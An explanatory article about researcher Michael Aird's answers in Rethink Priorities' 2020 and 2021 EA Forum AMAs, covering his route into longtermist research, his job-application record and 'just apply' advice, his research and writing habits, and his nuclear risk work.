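# Michael Aird's answers about his research career in the Rethink Priorities AMAs of 2020 and 2021

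## Where and when did Michael Aird answer questions about his work at Rethink Priorities?

The researcher Michael Aird joined Rethink Priorities (RP), a research organisation that advises funders and other decision-makers, around November 2020 and later co-led its AI governance team. He answered questions about his work in two threads that RP held as an organisation on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), in December 2020 and November 2021. He posts there as MichaelA. He also commented in an October 2021 hiring thread. He seems never to have held his own public question session about the job.

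The Forum is the main public discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. In an "ask me anything" thread, or AMA, readers post questions for a person or organisation as comments, the hosts reply underneath, and anyone else may join in. The format came from IAmA, a section of Reddit, according to the EA Forum's *Ask Me Anything* page, which also lists the Forum's AMAs. Hosts have included charity founders, grant-makers and a former US Assistant Secretary of Defense. RP held one in December 2019, before Aird arrived, and then one in each of the next two winters.

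### Rethink Priorities and its longtermist restart

Peter Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities (RP) in 2018. In *AMA*, a solo thread from July 2023, Wildeford described RP as a group that works with foundations and non-profits to find pressing opportunities to improve the world, works out strategies for them and then carries out some of that work itself. In its December 2019 AMA, RP said it spent 80% of its time on farmed and wild animal welfare. Its other subjects included nuclear risk and the growth of the EA movement.

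Aird joined RP for a different line of work, longtermist research. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and longtermist researchers spend much of their time on risks that could end or permanently damage civilisation. RP had done a little longtermist work before, and Davis (2020), in *Ask Rethink Priorities Anything (AMA)*, announced a plan to "relaunch" it over the next few years.

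In that thread, Wildeford, who then went by Peter Hurford, wrote that the restarted longtermist department had only recently grown beyond one person and was still drawing up a research agenda. Linchuan (Linch) Zhang, a forecaster and Aird's colleague on the team, called it new and less established than RP's other areas. He said it had little history of funding, almost no public work apart from some research on nuclear risk, and no well-vetted plan. RP expected to enter 2021 with about $121,000 set aside for longtermism and wanted $403,000 to $414,000 more. In late October, Zhang had forecast that this department was more likely than the others to miss its target, but by December he thought his figures had been too pessimistic.

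A year later, RP had grown from the 16 people in Davis's 2020 post to 28 in the staff list published with the November 2021 thread, but the longtermist department had not grown on paper. Eleven of the 28 worked on animal welfare and two, Aird and Zhang, on longtermism, with Wildeford overseeing them. The subject matter had changed, as RP was now launching a programme on AI governance, meaning work on the laws, policies, institutions and company practices that shape how AI is built and used. By spring 2022, Rethink Priorities was describing two separate longtermist teams. One studied how AI might be developed and deployed and what grant-makers and policymakers should do about it. The other, on general longtermism, studied very large projects and which intermediate goals longtermists should pursue.

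Throughout the period of these threads, at most a handful of people did longtermist research at RP. Aird was therefore drawing on his own experience and that of very few colleagues when he generalised about how it went.

### December 2020

Davis posted the first thread on 13 December 2020, and the staff began answering on 15 December. His post described Aird as an associate researcher with a background in political and cognitive psychology and teaching, followed by longtermist research at Convergence Analysis and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Aird was then living in Western Australia and planning to move to Oxford in March. He asked one reader a clarifying question on 14 December and wrote most of his answers between 16 and 20 December. In March 2021 he added a journalist's remark on the value of typing fast.

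Much of what he wrote there answers twelve questions about research as a craft from one reader, Denis Drescher. The topics included reading versus thinking, self-consciousness about early drafts, how to learn a new field, what to do when tired, and whether typing speed matters. None of the questions was specific to RP, and several of Aird's colleagues answered them too. Drescher then asked whether anyone would mind if he reposted the material question by question. Aird agreed, and the questions reappeared on the Forum as a sequence called *Researchers Answering Questions*.

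Other readers asked how a newcomer could become competitive for research jobs, and Aird answered by describing his own applications. They also asked which longtermist efforts he rated most highly and whether posting on the Forum had brought him useful feedback. He could discuss feedback only on posts he had made before joining Rethink Priorities, because he had not yet published anything from his work there. His December 2020 answers, written in his first weeks in the job, also mostly describe how he had worked over the previous year or so, largely for other employers and partly independently, rather than research at Rethink Priorities.

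### October and November 2021

Zhang opened the hiring thread. Rethink Priorities (2021) was advertising four posts, two in general longtermism and two in AI governance, with applications closing on 24 October. The thread was up by 9 October, when Zhang edited it to point readers to comments by Aird and a former visiting fellow about working on the team. Zhang's list of drawbacks included the lack of a senior longtermist researcher. Because he was partly responsible for the hiring, RP's policy kept him from discussing the job privately with candidates, in case he leaked something about the criteria to people in his network, so he answered questions publicly. Aird also answered there, and his comments included a list of what he liked and disliked about RP as an employer.

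Wildeford posted the second AMA on 15 November 2021, and the staff began answering on Friday 19 November. Aird was now a researcher on nuclear war and on AI governance and strategy. He was also a research scholar at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and a part-time guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which makes grants to projects that support the EA community.

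The questions had changed as RP grew. One reader recalled a common belief that EA organisations could not turn money into work because they lacked managers and operations staff, and asked how RP had hired so many people so quickly. In the replies published by Rethink Priorities, Aird disagreed with the premise. He thought the shortages still existed but RP had always been unusually good at getting around them, which was a major factor in his choice between job offers in late 2020. In another comment in the thread, he listed the lessons he drew from his first year. Because Aird had by then worked at RP for a year, these answers deserve more weight on what the job was like than anything he wrote in 2020.

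The EA Forum listing includes only one solo AMA by Aird, "I knew a bit about misinformation and fact-checking in 2017. AMA, if you're really desperate." He posted it on 11 May 2020, half a year before he joined RP, and it drew 17 comments, against 135 for each of the two RP threads. Among his colleagues, Zhang held a solo AMA in June 2020 as an amateur forecaster of COVID-19, and Wildeford held one in 2023. Searches found no solo thread by Aird missing from the listing, and the posts by MichaelA from August 2022 to June 2023 are mainly research reviews, project ideas and job notices.

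### How far the answers can be trusted

The most obvious reason for care is that both AMAs asked for donations and explained how to give. The link to Aird was direct in 2020, when Wildeford explained that the longtermist money would start an internship programme and pay the salaries of the existing longtermist staff, who included Aird.

One exchange from Davis's thread suggests how much this may have mattered. A reader asked whether RP would be a good place to donate for someone who cared only about preventing the most extreme suffering. Saulius Šimčikas, who studied farmed animals at RP, replied that it was unlikely to be the best choice because reducing extreme suffering was not its only aim. Aird answered a day later that he liked the existing replies, but added in RP's favour that its work on building the EA movement and on forecasting could each reduce suffering indirectly. He then gave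 reasons to discount his opinion. He had been at RP for a month and worked on neither subject, and he wrote, "I now work for Rethink, so I might be biased". He deserves credit for the warning, which was accurate. His additions favoured RP, as one would expect from an employee, though Šimčikas, also an employee, had given a less favourable answer.

In the hiring thread, Aird had an interest in attracting applicants. He told people who wanted a call about the job that they would probably do better to apply, since the first stage took two hours or less, but he mentioned giving much the same advice the day before to someone interested in the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he no longer worked.

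The answers are also informal, and some were revised as soon as someone objected. A reader who worked with QURI, a small research group, asked how much more good he would do at RP. Zhang tried to estimate the dollar value of a researcher's year from how much RP's advice improved funders' decisions. Aird objected that a dollar added to the movement's funds need not be worth the same as a dollar steered towards a good use, and tentatively suggested which was worth more. Zhang answered that advice usually improves a grant by less than its full value, perhaps by 20 to 50%, and that a grant-maker normally stands between the donor and the people doing the work, so it is easy to count the same benefit twice. Aird conceded that he had not had this in mind, which felt "a bit embarrassing". He kept the distinction but withdrew his guess about which was worth more. He then added a note saying that he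 had further reasons for his original view, connected with his work at the EAIF, which he had not given.

That last remark is relevant to everything else he wrote in these threads. His comments are incomplete, even though they are long and look like thinking aloud, full of brackets and second thoughts. In December 2020 another commenter suggested to him that people share their writing only in small circles because a public post may be misread and brings the writer little in return. Aird agreed that there were many cases for holding back, and said he had a decent amount of unpublished work himself. His managers, his colleagues and possible future employers could all read what he wrote in the threads. He also didn't have to answer any particular question, so little can be inferred when he left one unanswered.

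Still, staff evidently felt able to answer candidly under the organisation's name, even with a fundraising notice at the top of the page. Asked about RP's biggest mistakes, Šimčikas published a list of his own, which ranged from articles nobody acted on to hating himself almost daily for not working enough. Aird's admissions are milder, but he made them under the same conditions, and there is no particular reason to think he was hiding anything worse.

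Aird's answers are useful as evidence more because of when he wrote them than because of their tone. He wrote in December 2020 without knowing whether the new department would be funded, and in November 2021 without knowing what would become of the AI governance programme, so he could not fit his early choices to a later success, as career memoirs tend to do. Others can also compare the plans he described with what happened. For example, he planned to move from Western Australia to Oxford, and his later Forum profile gives Oxford as his location and his job as senior research manager, co-leading the AI governance team. He has since left, and Rethink Priorities' *Michael Aird* page calls him a former senior research manager. The evidence for his motives and working habits is mostly his own word, given at the time and with many hedges.

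## How did he get into research, and why did he choose Rethink Priorities?

When a reader of Davis's December 2020 thread asked how people could become competitive for research jobs in effective altruism, Aird answered partly with his own history. He had come to the field with little relevant preparation. His main obsession before psychology had been stand-up comedy. He then did a research-focused honours year in psychology and published a paper, but in an area with little bearing on longtermist work. After that, he joined Teach For Australia, a two-year programme that involves teaching in a high school.

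He learned about EA in late 2018, midway through the teaching programme, and spent about a year and a half getting up to speed, "rather obsessively", he says. During 2019, while still teaching full-time, he applied for about 30 roles, mostly in research at EA organisations. He got two offers, one in operations and one in research.

Aird received the research offer before he had written anything for the EA Forum, and he lacked most of the background the employer had asked for. He was almost certain that he got it because of his work test, a sample task employers use to assess applicants. The task was in effect to write a Forum post on a given topic, and his answer later became one of his first posts. He also felt lucky that the employer had let him get as far as the test.

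In March 2020 he started working remotely from Australia for Convergence Analysis, a research group based in the UK and Europe. Until about August he also wrote grant applications part-time for a climate change company. He then did a three-month summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which focuses on reducing suffering, before joining RP. By December he had, by his own count, about a year and a half of full-time research experience, a third of it in academic psychology.

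### Why did he get more offers in 2020?

Aird applied for about 11 roles in 2020 and received four offers, all for research at EA organisations. He later gave a different total for 2019, which affects the comparison between the two years.

| | Applications | Offers | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, as he gave it in December 2020 | about 30 | 2 | 7% |
| 2019, as he recalled it later | about 20 | 2 | 10% |
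| 2020 | about 11 | 4 | 36% |

Aird thought he already had relevant skills in 2019 but lacked clear signals of them, such as a relevant job or degree. Employers often rejected him based on his CV, but he often did well enough when they gave him a work test or interview. Both of his offers that year followed work tests. By late 2020 he had an EA research job on his CV and had written about 35 public posts.

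Wildeford, then RP's co-director and hiring researchers, partly supported this. He wrote in the same thread that a thoughtful Forum post was one of the best ways for a would-be researcher to stand out, and that he had seen many great hires do it.

But Aird's list of causes doesn't fit the theory very well. Three of the five are about getting better at research: he had more time once he stopped teaching, writing posts forced him to learn, and readers' comments taught him more. The other two, the job on his CV and the posts as samples of his work, are signals. He published the list and the theory a minute apart without mentioning the difference. If he improved a lot during 2020, some of the employers who rejected him in 2019 may have judged him correctly.

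He may also have chosen his applications better. In 2019 he applied for roles of many types and levels of ambition, including some outside EA and some outside research. In 2020 he applied mostly for research roles, and he thought all of them were at EA organisations. Dropping the applications least likely to succeed would have raised his success rate, but he was probably not a good judge of which those were, since both of his 2019 offers were for jobs he hadn't expected to suit him.

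The effect of contacts is harder to separate from that of signals, because Aird's posts produced both. In 2019 he needed to switch fields and lacked a professional network, and at the start of 2020 he still knew few EA researchers. His posts then led a more experienced researcher to get in touch, and their conversation substantially changed his career plans. In notes from about August 2020, published in *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum* (2021), he wrote that posting had improved his thinking and his network and had made him better known, though he was unsure how much being known mattered. Other job seekers seem to have put less weight on contacts. In *Thank You For Your Time*, a 2024 study of people looking for EA jobs, the need to switch fields came up as a barrier 19 times and the lack of a professional network only seven times.

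There may also have been more places to apply to. Aird and his colleague David Bernard welcomed the growing number of fellowships and visiting posts. One of Aird's four offers was presumably for his three-month fellowship, which is much less risky for an employer than a permanent appointment.

Finally, the numbers are small. If six offers fell at random among 41 applications, four or more would land in the 2020 batch about 3.5% of the time, so pure luck is unlikely. But with his later figure of 20 applications for 2019, the chance rises to about 10%, which is not very unlikely.

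The best evidence for the signals theory is the pattern within 2019, since it doesn't depend on comparing two years. But this evidence is weakened by the fact that EA organisations commonly use work tests, so most people they hire will have passed one, whatever their CV looks like. If signals were the main problem, Aird's pass rate for CV screens should have risen sharply in 2020 while his pass rate for work tests stayed about the same. He didn't give the yearly counts needed to check this. A lack of signals probably did delay his first research job, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 7% to 36%.

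### What did he like about Rethink Priorities?

Aird chose Rethink Priorities (RP) over other offers in late 2020, partly because it had succeeded in finding managers and operations staff. He gave his fullest comparison of RP with the alternatives in RP's hiring thread in October 2021. By then he had worked there for most of a year, so the reasons he listed explain why he stayed at least as much as why he joined. For example, he was excited about RP's internship programme, but he hadn't known about it when he accepted the job.

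Aird compared RP with FHI, think tanks, academia, grant-making and other options, and warned that he had written quickly and been influenced by Zhang's list. The first advantage he listed was a good chance of playing an important role in a team that might grow for several years without getting worse, and that could make good use of inexperienced people. This is close to the reason he gave for originally choosing RP.

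He also liked having both freedom and criticism. He could drop a planned post and write a different one, or take time to run a workshop for a training programme. But he sometimes got excited about the wrong things, and his manager and colleagues corrected him. He expected that with freedom alone he would achieve less and feel more "existential dread" about whether his work mattered.

Zhang, by contrast, listed having less research flexibility than at FHI or in academia as a drawback, and thought RP's way of working was poorly suited to revolutionary discoveries. He partly took this back after applications closed. Wildeford and Aird had fully supported him when he felt uneasy about moving straight into AI governance and instead spent a while brainstorming and contacting people about odd ideas. Aird expected to have somewhat less flexibility in future and thought that would be an improvement.

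Lizka, a visiting fellow whom Zhang supervised in summer 2021, wrote in *Reflection on my time as a Visiting Fellow at Rethink Priorities* that choosing and narrowing topics had probably taken too long. Zhang helped by breaking projects into small steps with deadlines, such as three hours of reading or a rough list of ideas to share.

Remote work was on both of Zhang's lists because he liked avoiding a commute but missed chatting with coworkers. Aird valued being able to work from Australia while his partner performed at festivals there. He minded the isolation less, but he often worked among other researchers at Trajan House, the Oxford building that housed FHI and many other EA organisations. Tom, a visiting fellow whom Aird managed, found remote work "super challenging" and felt out of his depth among his colleagues. He described Aird as very understanding when Tom fell into negative spirals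 over his work, and he still recommended RP highly.

RP's low interest in academic papers was a drawback for Zhang and a mild advantage for Aird, who liked writing and publishing but didn't want to be required to produce papers. Aird also thought the pay was good and well above FHI's. Zhang said the range for researchers was $65,000 to $85,000.

Aird shared Zhang's complaint that RP had no senior longtermist researchers. He added that he often had no colleague with expertise in his subject, particularly nuclear risk, and had to look for advice outside RP. He also thought there was a decent chance that full-time grant-making would do more good in the near term, and he knew from experience that it was fun, with varied tasks, quick results and grateful recipients. He stayed in research because he thought his best long-term path was probably managing other researchers, and that RP was a sensible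 place to learn how.

Although Zhang and Aird were recruiting when they wrote, and Lizka admitted finding few downsides, their complaints overlap enough to be believable. RP seems to have suited people who could direct their own work and find company elsewhere, and Aird could do both by late 2021.

### "Don't think, just apply!"

Aird's best-known advice grew out of his 2019 job search. In his March 2021 notes, he was already telling people that they applied for too few things, whether ambitious or safe. In the hiring thread that October, he urged people to apply to RP rather than arrange a call. He explained that the first stage was short and that most applicants would never receive an offer, so time spent deciding whether to accept one was mostly wasted.

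He said he hadn't checked this by laying out the costs and probabilities, but a simple version is easy. Suppose the first form takes *A* hours and deliberating takes *D* hours. Let *p* be the chance of an offer and *q* the chance that deliberating would end in a decision not to apply. Deliberating first takes *D* + (1 − *q*)*A* hours on average. Applying first takes an average of *A* + *pD* hours, because the applicant only deliberates if an offer arrives. Ignoring the later stages, applying first saves time when *qA* < (1 − *p*)*D*.

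If the form takes two hours, the chance of an offer is 7% (Aird's 2019 rate), and the deliberation is a half-hour call with Zhang, then skipping the call before applying saves the applicant time only if fewer than about 23% of callers would have decided not to apply. Counting Zhang's half hour too raises the threshold to 47%. So Aird was right about people already fairly sure to apply, but a short call could easily be worthwhile for somebody with one serious doubt. If the form takes only half an hour, his argument works for almost everyone.

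Aird published the full case in April 2022 in *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, with Akash as co-author. They suggested about 20 applications a year for people looking for work and about five for people who weren't. They called both numbers "pretty made up" and based them mainly on what Aird had done himself. They still wanted people to think about which kinds of job to pursue, and to think hard once they reached a long work test or an offer. They argued that even unsuccessful applications teach people about their fit for a role and bring them to employers' attention.

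Aird's own history illustrates this. In 2019 he reached the end of one selection process but got no offer, partly because he was unwilling to leave his teaching job before the end of the year. A related organisation then invited him to apply for a similar role with a later start date, which led to one of his two offers. For one of the two, the employer changed what it was looking for to suit him. However, this is the experience of someone for whom the method worked.

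In June 2022 he followed up with *Interested in EA/longtermist research careers?*, a list of resources for people like the more than 200 he estimated he had advised since 2020. He adapted parts of it from material for applicants RP had turned down. It covers funding, career planning and how to write well, but it puts applications first and presents independent research as often only a backup, because people who work entirely alone tend to be less happy and learn more slowly. His emphasis had been different in December 2020, when he credited much of his success to posting on the Forum and thought that starting earlier might have got him an offer sooner.

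Readers raised several objections in the comments on Michael Aird and Akash's post. One feared that many casual applications would cause employers to overlook good candidates. Aird answered that weak applications take very little time to reject. Another reader worried about displacing someone who needed the job more, and who might then leave EA or build more powerful AI. Aird replied that the first choice is often much better than the second, that the runner-up often finds something else, and that employers sometimes hire nobody when no candidate is good enough. The reader wasn't fully convinced, having once hired from a group of candidates who were practically tied.

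A more practical complaint was that first-stage application forms can be daunting. One reader was probably not going to apply to Aird's employer because the form asked how best to spend $10 million on improving the long-term future, which is hard to answer in an hour, especially for people who have thought about it before.

### Does the advice still hold?

The most direct criticism of Aird's advice came from Dee Kathuria, a recruiter at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. In the July 2025 *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, Kathuria recalled following the advice about two years earlier and burning out halfway through the job search. Kathuria then volunteered at several organisations and chose roles more carefully. The search took five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours.

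Aird replied that his post had said more than "just apply". He said it advised people not to deliberate for long when the first form is short, and that this worked best alongside rules for choosing which jobs to apply for. He expected that some people had gone too far, perhaps after reading only the title, but thought the post had been a useful nudge overall. He is right about the text, since more than 20 applications in five months is over twice the pace he recommended. But he chose the title, and his only evidence for the overall benefit was his own impression.

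Kathuria's hours are a bigger problem for him than the burnout. Kathuria spent about five hours per application, while the post had said first forms take 30 to 120 minutes. Farestvedt and Williamson's *Applying to EA orgs?* (2025) gives a similar figure. One of them applied to 16 EA organisations and spent more than 100 hours on the search before becoming a recruiter, despite having already held four part-time EA roles. Most of the time seems to go into the stages after the first form, and an applicant who does fairly well everywhere spends the most.

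Competition also appears to be stiff. In *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, LGlez (2025), drawing on experience as an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that job seekers kept receiving rejections that mentioned hundreds of applicants, while even established organisations sometimes struggled to hire. The difficulty in hiring favours Aird, since an employer who can't find the right person should welcome some unlikely candidates. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, also from 2025, takes the opposite view. Its author, who was only imagining being an employer, would be tempted to tell unsure applicants not to apply, and would try personal contacts before running an open hiring round.

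Lower odds of an offer make it even more wasteful to agonise over one in advance, but they also make each application less valuable and each rejection less informative. At Aird's 2019 success rate, about one in four people who made 20 independent applications in a year would get no offer. At a 2% success rate, about two in three would get none, and they would have learned little about whether they were suited to the work.

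These accounts are weak evidence about the current AI safety and governance job market, because none separates those jobs from other EA jobs and none is from 2026. Aird's view had hardly changed by December 2025. When he encouraged people to apply to Longview, where he was about to start work, he still recommended a "somewhat low bar" for applying if the job might suit the person very well, and saved intense scrutiny for the stage of a work trial or an offer. This approach still seems sound for short initial forms, but it would be safer to pause for thought before the first long work test, because applicants now seem to lose most of their time at that stage.

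## How did he say he chose questions, read, wrote and kept working?

Aird answered ten of Drescher's twelve questions in Davis's thread, skipping those about the best number of hours to work per day and which questions more people should answer. Drescher reposted them as *Researchers Answering Questions* and invited other researchers to add their views. Aird often reminded readers that he was still fairly new to research.

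### Choosing a question

Aird had said that he often just followed up ideas that seemed obvious in hindsight, and Drescher asked whether people can learn to spot them. Aird replied that people had already spotted many of these questions but hadn't worked on them. For example, a fair number of longtermists had wondered how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse, but he knew of nothing close to a thorough analysis until some recent unfinished work. Finding a question like this takes no special skill, and he pointed readers to a directory of open research questions.

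Aird suggested looking for questions that nobody had noticed by writing out in full an argument that people seem to be acting on. This exposes the argument's unstated assumptions, which a researcher can then examine. He thought this was a big part of what he had done in 2020. He also drew causal diagrams of how a catastrophe might happen, which sometimes revealed a missing step or another route to the same outcome. Defining terms precisely helped too. When his definition of something left out cases he would normally include, he sometimes found that the thing could happen in a way people hadn't considered. He was less sure that the diagrams and definitions would work for others.

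Zhang suspected that people who miss obvious questions usually have a motive, such as not wanting to find out that their own work is less important than they thought. If he is right, a directory of questions will be of limited help, because people will avoid the uncomfortable ones in it too.

Another reader asked for the three most valuable longtermist efforts. Aird favoured fundamental research over research on particular interventions. He listed totalitarianism, world government, the collapse and recovery of civilisation, malevolent actors, and the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. He said these topics might matter a great deal and that, as far as he knew, hardly anyone had studied them from a longtermist perspective.

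Aird later put much more weight on who would use the answer. In May 2021 he added notes on theories of change and related subjects to *MichaelA's Quick takes* (2019), a running thread of his short posts. A theory of change describes the steps by which a project is supposed to affect the world. He used an analogy with Steve Jobs, who leaned towards making what he expected customers to want, even if they didn't know it yet. Researchers can similarly answer questions that decision-makers already have, or ones that decision-makers haven't noticed. Aird thought the unnoticed questions were riskier, partly because a researcher can easily overrate them, but that success with one might matter more. He didn't say which kind to prefer. He based the notes on a document from before he worked at RP, so they are weaker evidence of what he learned there than their date suggests.

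In the slides for an early workshop, *Doing Impactful Research*, he mostly asked participants what they thought, but he also listed practical ways to choose questions, such as asking decision-makers, doing what a more senior person suggests, and keeping a running list of ideas and scoring them in a spreadsheet.

By September 2022 his recommendations were firmer. In *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, the slides for another workshop, he told participants to aim much higher than filling a gap in the literature. His bad example was a study of how more sunlight changes a worm's behaviour, which the researcher justifies by saying that earlier work used other worms. He also criticised the choice of someone who worries about nuclear war and studies French disarmament movements because they live in France, since France's arsenal isn't one of the biggest factors in the risk.

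In Aird's good example, the researcher starts by asking funders, policy people and other researchers what they are unsure about, and they say they don't know how best to prevent huge increases in nuclear arsenals. The researcher studies that question, puts the implications for these people at the top of the write-up and sends it to them directly. They can then pay for advocacy, diplomacy or further research, which makes a build-up, and therefore an extremely large nuclear war, less likely. Aird called planning backwards from the goal to the research "backchaining".

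This example has five links between the research and the reduced risk. If each had a 50% chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time. That may be why Aird also told participants that much of a project's value often comes from making the researcher better at later work.

His advice had changed since 2020, when he encouraged people to try a neglected question from a list and recommended fundamental research with little more than a reminder that personal fit matters. In 2021 he warned that a project's apparent relevance to an important cause was "a great start, but not enough". He also thought it was probably often best to start with applied work for identifiable users and move towards speculative and fundamental work over time.

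Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, a guide for students that draws mainly on Aird's workshop, bases the choice on the field instead of the researcher's experience. It recommends backchaining for well-defined problems, such as developing a vaccine against a specific disease. In a young field, where nobody can predict the concrete challenges, it may be better to start from the research and look for ways it could become useful. Most of the topics Aird listed in 2020 are in fields like that, so a beginner working on them has some reason to ignore his later advice. Aird had similarly asked in his earlier workshop whether paying too much attention to decision-makers would make researchers miss topics whose importance only becomes clear after someone studies them.

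### Reading and learning a new field

Drescher had heard that the philosopher Hilary Greaves recommends thinking about a problem before reading about it, to avoid being anchored by existing approaches. Aird had no explicit policy and wondered if he should have one. He leaned towards more reading, at least for the EA movement as a whole. In his view, its members too often thought hard by themselves and reinvented existing ideas under new names, which made the work harder for others to find and build on. People can read the experts and still disagree with them, so he wasn't calling for deference.

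Aird often scolded himself for reading too much before he started writing, which he put down to procrastination or a sort of perfectionism. But people kept telling him that he produced an unusually large amount, and some had suggested that he aim for more depth even if that meant producing less. He concluded that his feeling that he read too much might just be mistaken.

Bernard, an economist, saw thinking first as good practice for a researcher. He thought it was most valuable in philosophy and least valuable in applied economics, and pointed out that a fair amount of EA research summarises academic findings, which is hard to do by thinking alone. His colleague Jason Schukraft, who has a doctorate in philosophy, didn't favour thinking first; he said it depended on the context, and worried about spending two weeks on a problem that the right review article would have solved in an afternoon.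 The type of project therefore probably matters more than the researcher's discipline.

Aird told people to pay more attention to his colleagues' answers about learning a new field than to his own. He read Wikipedia articles, many abstracts and a few full papers, and he used podcasts, audiobooks and recorded lectures, including a Yale series on game theory. He also talked to people he already knew at least slightly, usually to get general reactions rather than expertise. If he had a possible project in mind, he took a lot of notes in the program Roam and began sorting them into sub-questions.

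Aird made little use of textbooks, flashcards or experts he didn't know, and the only reason he gave was that he had never actively decided to. His colleagues relied on these methods. Bernard read a couple of textbook chapters a week and made flashcards. Schukraft found talking to experts by far the most efficient method and put a fair amount of effort into maintaining a large network for this. Holly Elmore, a biologist who had started working on wild animal welfare in September, could contact basically anyone who had published on it because the field was so small.

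Their circumstances explain some of this. Bernard was doing a PhD in a subject with established textbooks, while Aird had started the year knowing few EA researchers and wrote on a wide range of topics. Aird's method takes little effort and requires no introductions, but it seems better for getting an overview than for catching mistakes that an expert would notice. He expected to talk to several experts for his next projects.

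### Drafts, doubts and feedback

Aird tended to wonder continually whether he was working on the right thing. He compared this habit to a computer that spends so much effort reordering its tasks that it never finishes any, an example he half remembered from the book *Algorithms to Live By*. To counter the habit, he tried to commit to an idea for a set time or until some milestone, and mostly not to reconsider it before then. He also reminded himself that he would have doubts about any project meant to improve the far future. If he would feel the same doubt about a good project as about a bad one, the doubt is almost no evidence against the project, though an unusual amount of doubt might be.

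To get better evidence, he showed people his ideas early. He described an idea to a couple of people, sent a rough draft to a couple more, circulated a fuller draft and finally posted it, stopping if the reactions and his own judgement suggested that it wasn't worth continuing. In 2020 he had tried this with some ideas that seemed obvious but that the relevant groups didn't seem to have discussed. He suspected that the ideas were unimportant or that he had missed an earlier discussion. Early readers thought most of them were at least plausibly important and new, so he developed those further.

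One idea turned out probably not to matter. He tidied the write-up slightly and put his conclusion near the start, so that others could skip the topic or check his reasoning. He felt a bit silly about the time he had spent, but compared it to betting on ten things with a 60% chance each and winning six. He admitted that he hadn't made any numerical predictions, so the comparison explains his attitude but doesn't show that his judgement was good.

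Schukraft also recommended sharing unpolished work, and said that early feedback is often much more valuable than late feedback. Drescher objected that many people already want to do this but are afraid that their first readers will think badly of them. Aird agreed but had no solution. He said that some of those fears are justified and it is hard to tell which, so people will have to experiment and ask someone they trust.

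He found comments on his published posts useful, but perhaps less useful than he had hoped. If three people praised a post, he couldn't tell whether another 22 readers had also liked it or had thought it was poor and kept quiet. Conversations with people further along in their careers and the results of his job applications were much more valuable to him. The main exception was a reader's one-sentence suggestion that led him to compile a database of published estimates of existential risk, which he ranked among his five most valuable posts of the year.

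Schukraft benefited more from public comments than Aird did. A stranger commented extensively on his posts about invertebrate sentience, and the two became regular collaborators. Schukraft was writing a series on a narrow technical subject, where an expert reader could correct him. Aird mainly wanted to know whether he was suited to research at all, and strangers' comments are a poor way to judge that.

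He also had views on how researchers should report their confidence. EA organisations use the term "reasoning transparency" for showing readers how sure the writer is and why, so that they can decide how far to change their minds. Muehlhauser (2017) wrote the standard guide to it for Open Philanthropy, and first recommended opening with a summary of the main points. In an April 2021 note in MichaelA's Quick takes, Aird popularised a distinction he had learned from others, between a person's "independent impression" and their overall belief. An independent impression is what they would believe if they ignored the fact that other people disagree, though they may still take account of those people's reasons. He wanted people to say which of the two they were reporting. Otherwise a group can become too confident, because each member counts the others' agreement as new evidence when they are all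 repeating the same few opinions.

His example was his own impression that a permanent authoritarian regime, or some other lasting dystopia, might be more likely than human extinction. Because he thought few specialists agreed, he held the view less confidently and was less willing to act on it, but still thought it worth reporting. He was still promoting reasoning transparency in August 2022, when he discussed it on the podcast Hear This Idea. According to Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea*, he also discussed simple ways to improve research writing and the uses of quantitative thinking.

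### Motivation, tiredness and typing

Drescher asked how the staff stayed motivated when they made no progress on a hard problem for a week or more. Aird wasn't sure this had ever happened to him. He often doubted whether his goal mattered or whether anybody would use his work, but he counted ruling out a bad approach as progress. His estimate of the days of work remaining was often higher at the end of the week than at the beginning, because he had discovered that some parts were harder than he thought. Drescher, who had tended to count only achieving specific goals as progress, found this helpful.

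Working long hours came naturally to Aird. He was curious, he wanted to make things he was proud of, and he liked attention from people he respected, though he watched that last motive closely because it could become a problem. Working too many hours sometimes wore him down, but he was more likely to be worn down by a lack of autonomy or by feeling that the work wasn't valuable or wasn't teaching him anything he would use later. So he struggled to finish projects in areas he was about to leave, even when he thought they were worth finishing well.

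He had previously been just as absorbed in comedy, psychology and teaching. He admitted that his motivation might fade as he got older and EA became less new, though he thought it probably wouldn't. He warned that people vary a lot and that he wasn't recommending any of this.

| | How he stays motivated | What he does when tired | Typing speed (words per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aird | Curiosity, pride in the work, attention | Switches to easier tasks or works less | 92 |
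| Schukraft | Finds the work fascinating | Mostly carries on; exercise helps | Unknown |
| Bernard | Plans each day the night before | Stops for the afternoon | 85 |
| Zhang | No answer | Drinks a lot of caffeine | 58 |

Bernard was working six days a week, two for RP and four on his PhD, which may be why he relied on a schedule. His method is probably the most useful for readers who don't share Aird's temperament, because it doesn't depend on enjoying the task.

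When Aird was tired, his mind wandered if he tried to read anything long. He could still write, but if he was very tired, he later found the result unclear and full of typos. So when he was tired, he commented on other people's drafts, answered messages and planned. His hours were flexible, so he could make up lost time on other days.

The question about typing speed came from Drescher's theory that slow typing interrupts thought. Aird and Bernard doubted typing speed mattered much, although Aird noticed he might be taking his own for granted. Zhang, the slowest of the three who gave a speed, had spent 53 minutes practising that year and thought a few more hours could be worthwhile. Schukraft didn't think he was fast either, but he had never felt held back by his typing.

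Aird said less about whether researchers need an "exploratory" mindset, by which Drescher meant being curious, trusting and willing to take risks. He guessed that this mindset was usually more useful than a cautious one and that he mostly had it. Schukraft called it a must but didn't know how to cultivate it.

### The nuclear risk project

Aird's main project in his first year at RP was its research on nuclear weapons, which he took over. RP had begun the work in 2019 under Luisa Rodriguez and paused it when she left in early 2020. In *Overview of Rethink Priorities' work on risks from nuclear weapons* (2021), he gave the project's two guiding questions: how much effective altruists should prioritise nuclear risk, and how best to reduce it. The series that collects the results, *Risks from Nuclear Weapons*, already had posts on which nuclear wars should worry people most and how many people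 a war between the US and Russia would kill.

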